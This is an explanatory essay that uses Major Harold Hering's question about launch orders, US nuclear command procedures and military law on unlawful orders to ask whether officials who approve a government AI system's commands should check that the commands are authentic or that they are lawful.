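# Authentic or Lawful: What the Signers of Government AI Commands Should Check

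## What did Major Hering ask, and what are the two checks?

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to take part before an act can go ahead. Governments use such rules for acts that no official should be able to perform alone, and the standard example is launching a nuclear missile. Whoever designs the rule must also decide what those people should check. They might confirm that an order comes from the person entitled to give it, or they might judge whether the order is lawful, and they can do the first perfectly without doing the second. US missile crews make the first check. Governments face the same choice when they require several officials to approve an instruction before an AI system acts on it. The best-known dispute about the difference began half a century ago with a question from a trainee.

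### The question and its consequences

Harold Hering was a US Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War. In late 1973 he was at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, training to be one of the officers who launch Minuteman nuclear missiles from underground control centres. As he told it in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he was satisfied with the safeguards on the launch crews. Two officers decode a launch order separately, compare their results and turn their keys together, so that neither can launch alone. Then the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, in which the United States would fire first. Hering noticed that he had heard a great deal about checks on the crews but nothing about checks on the person who orders a launch. After class he asked the instructor about this and was told to put the question in writing.

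In his letter, Hering worried that he might one day have to launch on an "invalid, unlawful order", and he asked how he could be sure of taking part in "a justifiable act". He said he would turn his key on command, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be putting blind faith in the judgement of one man, the president, and health, personality and politics might all affect that judgement.

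Most people know a shorter version of the question, like the one in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, where Hering asks how he can know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who has followed the case since the 1970s, gives a fuller wording in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), in which Hering asks whether the order is lawful, whether it is legitimate, and whether it comes from a sane president. In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) paraphrases the question as whether the order is "legal, considered, and sane". The passages of the letter that Hering read aloud to Radiolab do not contain the word "sane", and his question was broader and more polite than the well-known version.

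The Air Force pulled Hering from the course about six days before graduation, so he never served on a missile crew, though summaries of the case sometimes call him a crewman. Senior officers told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no "need to know", the military's test for giving anyone classified information. At one hearing a military judge offered to tear the question up, but Hering still wanted an answer. He appealed, wrote to members of Congress and the president, and eventually asked for other duties. Instead the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, took him off flight status, permanently disqualified him from its reliability programme for nuclear personnel and withdrew his top secret clearance. On 13 January 1975 the New York Times reported that an Air Force panel had recommended his discharge, and he left the service that year.

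Retellings often compress these events into one. Responsible Statecraft (2021) says Hering lost his duties "for even asking". The front page of the November 1975 newsletter that opened with the Federation of American Scientists' *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975) said that the Defense Department "immediately" dismisses Air Force officers who ask about such matters. Hering was removed from training quickly, but his career ended slowly, with more than a year passing between his question and the panel's recommendation. "Discharged" also doesn't seem quite the right word for how his career ended. Hering told Radiolab that he was ordered to retire after his appeals ran out, and he called himself a retiree in his correspondence with Rosenbaum.

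Writers often mention Hering's question alongside a later boast by Richard Nixon, who was president at the time. Nixon said he could leave the room and, in under half an hour, sixty or seventy million people would be dead (accounts differ on the number). Radiolab dates the remark to the summer of 1974, months after Hering asked his question, so it cannot have prompted him.

### The Air Force's case, and Hering's

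The Air Force said it discharged Hering for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". It also held that an officer did not need to know how he would recognise a launch order as lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", and that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders.

The Air Force had a serious reason for being so rigid. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, explained to Radiolab that deterrence works only if the other side believes the United States will respond in kind. Wellerstein added in the same programme that the threat loses credibility once people at the bottom of the chain of command are allowed to decide for themselves. On this view, Hering did harm by voicing his hesitation, whether or not he would have turned the key.

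General Russell Dougherty headed the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force. In a statement that Radiolab's reporter read to Hering, Dougherty said he had examined the record and found that Hering had promised several times to turn his keys on an authentic order from proper authority, but had attached a condition each time. According to Dougherty, Hering said he would turn them if he thought the order was legal, if he thought the circumstances called for a launch, or if he was convinced of "a rational moral necessity". Hering replied, "Nowhere did I say that."

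Neither man's account is conclusive. According to *Retrenchment*, Swiech's (2014) thesis on the general's career, Dougherty took over the command on 1 August 1974. Hering had left the course months earlier, so Dougherty was describing a file he had read. Hering was there, but he was speaking more than forty years later. The letter supports Hering on the main point, since he wrote in it that he would turn the key. On legality, the two accounts are closer than either man acknowledged, because an officer who tells a board of inquiry that his oath covers only lawful orders has, in effect, stated one of Dougherty's conditions. The letter, as Hering read it out, does not support Dougherty on the conditions about circumstances and moral necessity. The hearing record would presumably settle the matter, but when Radiolab interviewed Wellerstein, he had not seen the Air Force's side and was still filing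 for access to it.

In his list, Dougherty treated authenticity as part of the promise, something any officer would naturally insist on, but counted legality among the "subjective" conditions that made the promise worthless. The disagreement is about which conditions belong in the promise.

### Three questions in one

Hering had combined three questions: whether the order is authentic, whether it is lawful, and whether the person giving it is fit to decide. In his letter, "unlawful" concerns the second question and the worry about a president's health and personality concerns the third, but "invalid" is ambiguous. Steve Jonak, a former Vandenberg trainee who became a maths teacher, recalled in The Kirkwood Call's *They did what* (2011) a form on which trainees promised to launch on "a valid order by the president of the United States". A trainee could sign that believing he had promised to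 obey any order with the right codes, or only legal orders.

Hering did not need to ask about authenticity, because his training had covered it. Rosenbaum's slogan for the case, "Who authenticates the authenticator?", is memorable but a little misleading, because a code can help to establish that the order came from the president but not that the president is sober.

Fitness is the hardest of the three for subordinates to do anything about. Rosenbaum repeats a report that James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, grew so uneasy about Nixon's behaviour that he sent word down the chain of command that anyone who received "unusual orders" from the president should check with him first. If that happened, Schlesinger improvised a kind of fitness check, relying on the fact that he knew the president and could watch him. A crew underground has only a coded message. Wellerstein notes that the Defense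 Department screens the people who handle nuclear weapons for reliability but that, as far as he can tell, nobody screens the president in a similar way. He is also unsure what a formal test would look like, since people with serious mental illness can be remarkably lucid. He worries less about a raving president, whose order he expects someone would find a way to avoid, than about an ill-advised or "spur of the moment" order, which might come from a president whom no doctor would call ill.

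A president's fitness also doesn't determine whether an order is lawful, since a drunk president can give a lawful order and a calm, healthy, well-briefed one can give an unlawful order. A government that solved the fitness problem would still need someone to ask whether orders are lawful. People lower down can seldom tell whether the person giving an order is fit, but those who receive it can at least try to answer the two checks, which are whether the order is authentic and whether it is lawful.

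### Authentic and lawful

An authentic order comes, unaltered, from the person or office entitled to give it. For US nuclear weapons, that person is the president alone. No general, admiral or defense secretary may order their use, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) heard at a hearing on nuclear authority. A lawful order is one that the giver has legal power to issue and whose content the law permits.

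Both definitions refer to the giver, so they can be confused. "Entitled" in the first refers to the giver's position, meaning whether people on this channel should act on that person's orders. "Legal power" in the second concerns the particular order. The case of General John Lavelle, who commanded the 7th Air Force, shows the difference. In 1972, the Air Force chief of staff fired him for allegedly conducting unauthorized air strikes against North Vietnam and ordering subordinates to falsify the mission reports. An airman who received one of those orders and checked where it came from would have found a genuine order from his own commander. But officials argued for decades about whether Lavelle had the power to give it. Senate hearings in 1972 found against him. In 2010, as NDU Press (2026) recounts, the Pentagon asked the Senate to restore his rank posthumously, and a Senate committee refused.

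Authenticity is a fact about where an order came from, and authentication is a procedure for checking this, such as comparing codes. A thief with the right codes can get a forged order through that procedure. Judgements of lawfulness can also be wrong, and they are usually slower and less certain. People with the same code book will agree on whether a code matches, but competent lawyers may disagree about whether an order is lawful, and they may need facts that the order does not contain.

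Military law addresses this difficulty partly through two ideas. The first is the presumption of lawfulness, which lets a subordinate treat an order from proper authority as lawful unless it is plainly unlawful. The second is the manifestly unlawful order, which an ordinary person would recognize as illegal without legal analysis. The presumption does not cover such an order, and the subordinate has a duty to disobey it.

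The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations. They are easiest to see in a setting less extreme than nuclear war. Suppose a government agency has an AI system that can search records and restrict bank accounts, and only the agency's director may instruct it. An AI command is an instruction from a government official for an AI system to carry out.

The director tells the system to freeze a fraud suspect's account, as a court order requires. The command is authentic and lawful, so it should pass both checks.

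If an intruder steals the director's credentials and tells the system to freeze a rival's accounts, that command is neither authentic nor lawful. Either check, done well, would stop it. The nuclear equivalent is a launch that nobody in authority ordered. Bruce Blair, a missile officer in the 1970s and later a researcher on nuclear command, told Rosenbaum that while serving he had worked out how to launch well over a hundred missiles without authorization.

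An inauthentic order can still pass as lawful. Suppose the law allows the director to suspend payments to a contractor whose licence has lapsed, but she has decided to give the firm another month. Her deputy disagrees and sends the suspension in her name. The deputy has no legal power to issue the command, so strictly speaking it fails the second half of the definition of a lawful order. But a reviewer who believes it came from the director will ask whether she could lawfully have given it, and she could. Only a check on authenticity catches the deputy, who has usurped a decision that belonged to her.

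The remaining case is an order that is authentic but unlawful. The director orders the system to identify the organisers of a protest from phone and payment records and to freeze their accounts. Her country's law requires a warrant for both the search and the freeze, and she has none. She wrote the command herself and sent it through the proper channel, and nobody altered it. An authenticity check correctly passes this command every time. A fitness check would probably pass it as well, since nothing suggests that the director is ill or confused.

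### What a signature can attest

Now suppose that the director cannot instruct the system alone, and her command takes effect only when three of five named officials approve it. Each official is a signer, a person who must be able to give or withhold approval before an AI command takes effect. In this arrangement, called a threshold authorization, a command takes effect once *k* of *n* named signers approve it. Here *k* is 3 and *n* is 5.

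When any three of five signers can approve a command (*k* = 3, *n* = 5), ten different groups of three can put one through. Up to *k* − 1 signers, here two, can be corrupt or careless without being able to pass a bad command by themselves. Up to *n* − *k*, also two, can be ill or unreachable without bringing the agency to a halt. Blocking a command takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, here three, whereas a single refusal is enough under a rule that two people must both agree. Moving from two-of-two to three-of-five therefore makes the system more tolerant of absences, but one signer can no longer block a command alone. If two of the five signers refused the protest command because it is illegal, the other three could still freeze the accounts.

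None of these numbers describes what the signers check. If all five check only where the command came from, the director can easily get a command approved, though a forger would struggle to. Adding more signers with the same instructions would not make it any harder for her.

A digital signature is a calculation that combines a secret key with the exact text of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the secret key signed that text and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show what the signer meant by it, or whether the signer read the whole message. Its meaning has to come from a rule, or from words that the signer signs along with the command. Those words could be "this command came from the director, unaltered", "I agree that the agency should do this", which is a judgement of policy, or "this command is lawful". A legal certifier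 is a signer whose approval states that the command is lawful, and who answers for that statement.

The outcome of the protest command depends on the rule's wording. Suppose the rule requires the signers to attest to authenticity. They confirm the director's credentials, check that the text they received matches the text she sent, and confirm that it came through the proper channel. Three of them approve, all three statements are true, and the system begins searching the phone records. If the rule instead required them to certify lawfulness, those same three approvals would be false. Certifying lawfulness honestly would also take different work, starting with looking for a warrant, which a signer who attests only to authenticity has no reason to do. The command, as the director wrote it, might not mention warrants.

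## What do nuclear launch crews check before they turn their keys?

When the two officers of a US missile crew turn their keys, they attest that an order is authentic. Before the order reaches them, other people and machines also check where it came from and whether it arrived intact.

### From the president to the silo

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, nicknamed the football, which holds a book of prepared strike options and equipment for calling a command centre. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), explains that the president must prove his identity to the command centre with a code on a plastic card, nicknamed the biscuit. The card cannot unlock a weapon, although people often call this "the nuclear codes". A correct code shows that the caller has the president's card, which is good but imperfect evidence that he is the president. After Ronald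 Reagan was shot in 1981, his card went into a hospital bin with his clothes and the FBI had to retrieve it. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. The command centre cannot tell from the code why the president wants a strike or whether the law allows it.

The command centre is normally the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there confirm the code and turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, the coded message that carries a launch order to the crews. It contains the strike plan number, the launch time, authentication codes, and the codes that unlock the missiles, reportedly in only about 150 characters. None of these items records whether anyone asked the president for his reasons. A second official does not have to agree with him either. Wellerstein once thought the order might have to pass through the defense secretary. He changed his mind after finding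 a 2015 Air Force doctrine document in which the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and after William Perry, a former defense secretary, told him the same.

The message reaches the launch crews within seconds, and they first check that it is complete and in the right format. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, which got most of its detail from Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, describes how crews copy a spoken message onto a template for its type. If part of it is missing or garbled, they ask for a repeat, from another launch centre if necessary. How the message arrives does not matter. An old maxim among crews held that if the site cook brings you a message with your lunch and it passes the checks, you act on it.

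A launch order must also match a set of one-time codes called the sealed authenticator. The crew keeps it with the launch keys in a small red box, which has two combination locks so that neither officer can open it alone. Nobody sees the codes until a crew needs them, and any damage to their container makes them void. The officers compare these codes with those in the message. A match is strong evidence that the message came from a command centre, but only indirect evidence that the president gave the order, because the crew never sees his card or hears his voice and must rely on the officers who did the earlier check.

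These comparisons have caught mistakes. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, described two in an email that accompanied Tovish's *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (2015). During the 1967 Middle East war, a nuclear-armed aircraft crew on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise one, and the sealed authenticators exposed the error. In the early 1970s, the Strategic Air Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one, which the format check exposed.

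Next the crew enters the number of the strike plan, which sets the missiles' targets, and unlocks the missiles with the codes from the message. Major Christopher Picinni, an Air Force code controller, compared this step to cocking a pistol in an interview for Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. At this step, a machine checks the codes. Since the crew receives them only with the order, the lock also guards against a crew that wants to launch without an order.

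At the appointed time, both officers turn their keys and launch switches together. The switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person cannot work them all. Turning them confirms that two people are present and willing, and sends the missiles one "launch vote". The missiles need a second vote from elsewhere before they fire. According to Knight-Boyle, going from receiving the order to launching the missiles can take as little as two minutes. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

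On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the fire-control key. Launching reportedly takes about 15 minutes and four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. A missile crew has two people but works from the same kind of message.

### What the second officer is for

The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and must understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it.

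The U.S. Air Force calls this the Two-Person Concept. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives the purpose as preventing a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure. Both members must have passed the reliability screening for nuclear personnel and completed the training. They must be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and they must take immediate steps to stop any they see. The rule applies in marked "no-lone zones", where the Air Force counts even an opportunity to tamper as a violation.

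So the second officer has a duty to intervene, but its extent depends on what "unauthorized" means. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) counts as deliberate unauthorized use a nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized, and any intentional launch without the approval of "proper command authority". A launch that the president orders through the proper channel is therefore authorized in this sense even if it is illegal, and the rule does not require the second officer to stop a colleague who carries it out correctly.

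The 2014 manual lets people depart from safety rules in an emergency, but a few prohibitions still apply. One forbids using a nuclear weapon without a "valid, properly authenticated" order. Crews use "valid" in a narrow sense that does not include lawfulness. In *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, a valid message is one that is complete and in the proper format.

The military also measures how well crews do this work. Peter Hayes used a freedom of information request to obtain a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) reports in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that the command wants an estimate of the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon within the time limit. The timeline covers receipt, decoding, validation, authentication and unlocking, but has no stage for checking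 legality. By this measure, a crew that missed the deadline because it stopped to consider whether an authentic order was lawful would have failed.

According to Wiese, the personnel reliability programme screens out both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. By that standard, doubt about whether an officer like Hering would obey an authentic order was itself a reason to disqualify him.

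### What the crew does not know

Knight-Boyle writes that the officers underground have "effectively no context" for a launch order. They do not learn from the message why the president gave the order, whether the United States is under attack, or what the target is. The crew enters a plan number, and when they check a missile's settings, its computer returns a target number, a delay in seconds and an option number between 1 and 2,400. An officer cannot tell from these whether the warhead will hit a missile silo or a city.

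Crews attend a briefing on the world situation before driving out to the site. Their control centres have had televisions since the mid-1970s and a slow internet connection since the early 2000s. An officer might therefore know that a war had begun, or be surprised by a launch order when the news had seemed calm. But general news is a poor basis for judging whether a particular strike is legal, because that depends on its target and the reason for hitting it. Military lawyers review the prepared options beforehand, and the crew has to trust their review.

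### The disputed order on Okinawa

One story, if true, shows a crew checking more than the codes. During the Cuban missile crisis, John Bordne was an airman at a nuclear missile site on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under US occupation. He told Aaron Tovish that early on 28 October 1962 a major at the island's operations centre broadcast the usual time check and weather report, followed by a three-part code. Normally the code did not match the crew's. This time all three parts matched, which meant the crew was to launch its four Mace B cruise missiles. The broadcast went to eight crews, who had 32 missiles between them.

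Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on Bordne's crew, hesitated. The military had not moved to DEFCON 1, the highest level of readiness, as it was supposed to before a launch. Three of his four targets were not in Russia. If an enemy attack had already begun, the crew thought, they should have felt it by then. Bassett pretended the transmission had been unclear and asked for a repeat, but the major read out the same order. When a lieutenant at another launch centre decided to go ahead, Bassett had two armed airmen sent to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without authorization. Bassett then told the major to raise the alert level or cancel the order, and the major cancelled it.

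Tovish acknowledged that he could not confirm the account. Bordne had heard only one end of the telephone calls between launch officers, Bassett had died in 2011, and no official record had surfaced. Kyodo News' *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* had earlier reported that a second veteran confirmed the story, but anonymously. Blair thought the account plausible.

George Mindling, who maintained the same type of missile in Germany and co-wrote a history of it, did not. In a January 2016 rebuttal in *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025) recalled leaving the story out of his book because he could not corroborate it. He later asked about the incident at a missile veterans' reunion that included members of the Okinawa unit, but nobody had heard of it. He found no record that Air Force units in the Pacific had reached DEFCON 2, as Bordne claimed, and argued that the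 alert level did not affect these missiles' readiness to launch. Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa from 1965 to 1966, told him that crews there received no mid-shift codes, had no launch keys and did not know their targets. Parts of the story, including the armed airmen, were missing from the version Mindling had heard years before. He concluded that something unusual may have happened that night but that Bordne's account exaggerated it.

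Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, so the procedures could have changed, and Mindling never served on Okinawa. But their objections concern the alert level and the list of targets, the two things that supposedly made Bassett suspicious. If Croce and Mindling are right about 1962, the crew could not have read the targets, and the alert level should not have made Bassett suspicious. The account is too weak to show that launch crews look beyond the code.

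Bordne's account would not show a crew judging lawfulness even if he remembered everything correctly. Bassett wanted to know whether the order was a mistake, which is a question about authenticity. He was ready to accept a rise to DEFCON 1 as an answer, though that would have made the order more believable, not more legal. The crew also wondered why the United States would strike countries that were not involved in the conflict. That comes close to a legal objection, but in Bordne's account they took it as another sign that the order was a mistake.

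### What a refusal would achieve

If an officer in a Minuteman control centre decides that an authentic order is unlawful and does not turn the key, that officer's crew cannot send its vote to launch. But a squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers each, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch. This is a threshold authorization with *k* = 2 and *n* = 5, so blocking the launch takes a refusal in *n* − *k* + 1 = 4 crews.

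Four officers can therefore stop a squadron if each sits in a different crew. Knight-Boyle writes that a launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, but this is true only when the six make up three whole crews. That happens in 10 of the 210 ways to choose six refusers from ten officers. In the other 200, at least four crews lose their vote and the launch is stopped. Any seven refusers would stop it, because they must come from at least four crews.

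Suppose each officer refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. A crew votes to launch only if both of its officers cooperate, so it withholds its vote with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)². The launch fails if at least four of the five crews withhold their votes, which has probability *q*⁵ + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*).

| Chance that each officer refuses | Chance that a crew withholds its vote | Chance that the squadron's launch is blocked | The same, if an aircraft supplies one vote |
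|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 51% | 20% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 24% |

The last column covers the case where the second vote comes from an airborne command centre, a possibility the National Park Service notes. One willing crew on the ground would then be enough to launch, so all five would have to withhold their votes to prevent it. The Air Force may not need even one ground crew. Picinni told Wiese that the missiles can be set to accept launch signals from the aircraft even if every crew in the complex has been compromised. But Cannon's information suggests that the aircraft's control over a missile is restricted until the ground crews allow it or the missile loses contact with them.

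Besides withholding their votes, crews can use an "inhibit" command to prevent a launch, and they test it every day with the real code. If one crew's inhibit command could stop everyone else, the figures in the table would be far too low. However, Wiese reports that several launch centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. He does not say how many are needed, or how other crews would cancel a single vote from a crew that had gone rogue. The table counts only withheld votes, not inhibit commands.

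It also covers only one squadron. If an order went to three squadrons and each officer refused with probability 0.3, the chance of blocking the launch in all three would be about 0.8%. A submarine, however, has no other crews to outvote an officer who refuses. If a launch needs all four of the officers and the captain cannot replace one who refuses, refusals at the same 30% rate would block it 76% of the time.

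The least realistic assumption is that the officers decide independently. All ten would receive the same message after the same training, and they might have watched the same news. In the extreme case, where either all refuse or none does, the chance of blocking is *p*. That is much higher than the table's figure when refusal is rare (10% instead of 0.6%) and somewhat lower when it is common (50% instead of 63%). A shared reason for doubt would therefore help most among officers whom the Air Force has selected and trained to obey, but the launch message does not contain one.

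## What does the law ask of a person who receives an unlawful order?

Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, disobeying an order is an offence only if the order was lawful. The same law would apply to a missile officer who refused to turn a key and a private who refused to sweep a floor. People who refuse an order have to be right about the law, and they learn whether they were only after they have refused.

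### The American rule

Article 90 of the code makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. In peacetime the maximum sentence is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, and in wartime it is death. Article 92 covers failure to obey other lawful orders. According to an article in Lawfare, Article 90 applies only to commands an officer directs at a particular subordinate, whereas Article 92 also covers general orders, such as those from the secretary of the Army.

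The *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2019), the rulebook for military trials, requires the prosecution to prove under Article 90 that the officer was the accused's superior, that the accused knew this at the time, and that the accused wilfully disobeyed a lawful command. The prosecution does not have to prove that the accused knew the command was lawful.

The code doesn't define "lawful". The Military Law Task Force's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), from a group that advises service members, quotes the definition in the military's trial manual, under which an order is lawful unless it conflicts with the Constitution, US law or lawful superior orders, or is otherwise beyond the authority of the official who issued it. The order also needs a valid military purpose, as the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals repeated in *United States v. Hayes* (2025), so a captain can't order a sergeant to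 paint the captain's house. The manual also says that conscience, religion and personal philosophy cannot justify disobeying an otherwise lawful order, which rules out an excuse that might have appealed to Hering.

A subordinate can act without first working through that definition. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, an order to perform a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful", and anyone who disobeys does so "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to "a patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime.

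If the case goes to trial, the military judge decides whether the order was lawful, perhaps months after the refusal. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic whose unit was preparing to join a United Nations force in Macedonia, refused to wear UN insignia because he believed that the order and the deployment were illegal. Despite his sincerity, a court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. In 2001 the highest military court upheld the conviction and confirmed that the judge decides lawfulness, not the panel that serves as a jury. The Project On Government Oversight's *Refusing Unlawful Orders* says that people are also deterred from refusing because the chain of command that issued a disputed order leads the prosecution of anyone who refuses it.

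Obeying an unlawful order can also be a crime. A soldier on trial for killing a prisoner, for example, can plead that he was following orders, but Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d) limits that defence. As the blog post *Another must read from Dan Maurer* (2024) quotes the rule, the defence fails if the accused knew the orders were unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

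Military Times' *Lawmakers urge troops to refuse illegal orders in video* says Article 92 creates a legal duty to disobey unlawful orders, but Article 92 penalises only disobedience of lawful ones. Another article in Lawfare finds a strong professional expectation to disobey, but no duty that the code backs with a criminal penalty. In practice, a soldier who shoots a prisoner on command is guilty of murder, not of a separate offence of obeying. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, however, states that troops have a duty to refuse orders to violate the law of war if the orders are clearly illegal or the troops actually know them to be illegal.

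| The order was in fact | Subordinate obeys | Subordinate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | An offence, however sincere the refusal |
| Unlawful, but not plainly so | A defence, unless the subordinate knew it was unlawful | No offence, if the judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Plainly unlawful | No defence | No offence |

In the cases covered by the middle row, a cautious subordinate has a strong reason to obey. Suppose an officer is 70% sure that an order is unlawful, but an ordinary person could not tell. If she obeys, she will probably have a defence, since she only suspects that the order is unlawful. If she refuses, there is a 30% chance that she has disobeyed a lawful order. Even if she is 90% sure, obeying is still the smaller legal risk for her. That changes only when the illegality is plain or she knows of it for certain.

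### How obvious must the illegality be?

The Nuremberg tribunal tried Germany's leaders under a 1945 charter. Under Article 8, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though it could reduce the sentence. The charter made no exception for someone who had failed to realise that the order was criminal. In their 1946 judgment, the judges wrote that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible", which concerns the defendant's freedom to refuse rather than his knowledge of the law.

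In the High Command case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officers, some of whom had passed criminal orders down to their troops. It held that a field commander was guilty of passing on an order only if the order was criminal on its face or he knew it was criminal. The judges did not expect a general at the front to analyze an order's legality as a lawyer would.

The most quoted statement of the idea comes from a later Israeli court ruling on the killings at Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956, the day the Suez war began, the army changed the curfew in a group of Arab villages to an earlier time, 5 p.m. A Border Police battalion had orders to shoot anyone outside after that hour, although many villagers were at work and could not have heard about the change. At Kafr Qasim the police killed 49 people, by the usual count, as they came home. Several officers in nearby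 villages had the same orders but let the residents through.

A military court convicted eight of the men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying over it like a "black flag". He excluded illegality that only a legal expert could detect. The breach had to strike the eye and revolt the heart, unless the eye was blind or the heart corrupt. A person needs no legal knowledge to apply Halevy's test but does need a working conscience, so the test is partly moral.

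The American test depends less on moral feeling. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam. Calley testified that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, which the captain denied. The judge instructed the panel that orders would excuse Calley unless he knew they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. On appeal, his lawyers argued for the standard of a person of "the commonest understanding", which would excuse a soldier unless even the least perceptive of his comrades would have known the order was unlawful. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973, reasoning that an order to kill unresisting civilians, including infants, would not excuse him under either standard. Chief Judge William Darden dissented, preferring the more lenient standard partly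 because the armed forces also demand obedience from people of limited intelligence.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, obedience excuses a crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence applies mainly to war crimes, where a soldier may be honestly mistaken about whether a building was a legitimate target. The United States has not joined the court.

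Italian military law expressly requires a soldier to refuse an order that is manifestly a crime and to report it to superiors. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order* (Sergio, 2026) traces the law's development from a repealed article of the peacetime penal code to the present rules. In less obvious cases, a soldier who thinks an order breaks the rules must tell the superior why, and must carry it out if the superior confirms it. American subordinates can also question orders, but the articles on disobedience contain no such procedure.

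### Between authentic and plainly unlawful

The law presumes that an authentic order is lawful unless it is manifestly illegal. This presumption doesn't cover a forged order, because nobody with authority gave it. Senior nuclear officers say that they too have a duty to refuse illegal orders, although they have lawyers to consult.

Many unlawful orders lie between those two points. They are authentic, but an ordinary person would not notice that they break the law. How many there are depends on how much a reader can tell from the order itself. A reader can recognize an order to take no prisoners as unlawful without any research. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies", Senator Mark Kelly (2026) wrote to him and cited the *Law of War Manual*, which forbids declaring that no quarter will be given.

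Unlawful orders involving elections are harder to recognize. In August 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) asked General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether he would refuse an order to seize election materials. She also asked him to confirm that he had no plans to send troops to seize ballots or voting machines, which she said a federal statute forbids. A lawyer can look up that statute in minutes, but a sergeant may never have heard of it. If his captain told him that the ballots were evidence in a fraud case, the order might sound like routine police support.

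Government lawyers sometimes disagree about whether an order is lawful. In September 2025 US forces began to attack boats that the government said were carrying drugs. Military Times, citing NBC News, reports that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which oversaw the strikes, had judged them unlawful the month before, and that officials in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel overruled him. It would be hard to convict a drone operator for not recognizing a strike as unlawful when Justice Department lawyers had judged the strikes lawful.

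Yet one strike in the same campaign came close to the *Law of War Manual*'s example of a clearly illegal order, which is firing on the shipwrecked. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), Kelly criticised a second strike on two people who had survived an attack on their boat. The administration defended the strike as lawful. Even when a rule is plain, people can dispute the facts, such as whether the survivors were still taking part in a fight.

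The agency director's command to trace protest organisers and freeze their accounts without the required warrants falls near the upper edge of this middle band. The missing warrants make it illegal, but investigators with warrants routinely search records and freeze accounts, and a signer who reads only the command can't tell that these warrants don't exist. Searching without a warrant may also violate rights without being a crime, so the command does not clearly match the *Manual for Courts-Martial*'s example of a patently illegal order.

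The word "protest" ought to worry an ordinary reader, but the director could leave it out and simply list account numbers and refer to a public-order investigation. If she wrote instead that she had no warrant and wanted to punish people for demonstrating, nearly anyone would see that the command was illegal. The act is the same in both versions, so how obvious its illegality is depends on what she writes. An official who knows that her order is unlawful has good reason to make it look ordinary.

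### The dispute over refusing orders

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video for service members and intelligence staff. They were Slotkin, Kelly and Representatives Jason Crow, Maggie Goodlander, Chris Deluzio and Chrissy Houlahan. They said "You can refuse illegal orders" and, moments later, "You must refuse illegal orders."

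Both statements have a basis in law, but "must" fits a plainly unlawful order, while "can" is the better word for the wide range of orders whose unlawfulness is less clear. A person who refuses one of those orders risks being wrong. The video did not explain this distinction. It also did not specify which orders the speakers had in mind or what troops should do if they received one, as the Washington Examiner's *Democratic veterans in Congress urge service members to refuse unspecified unlawful orders* (2025) noted.

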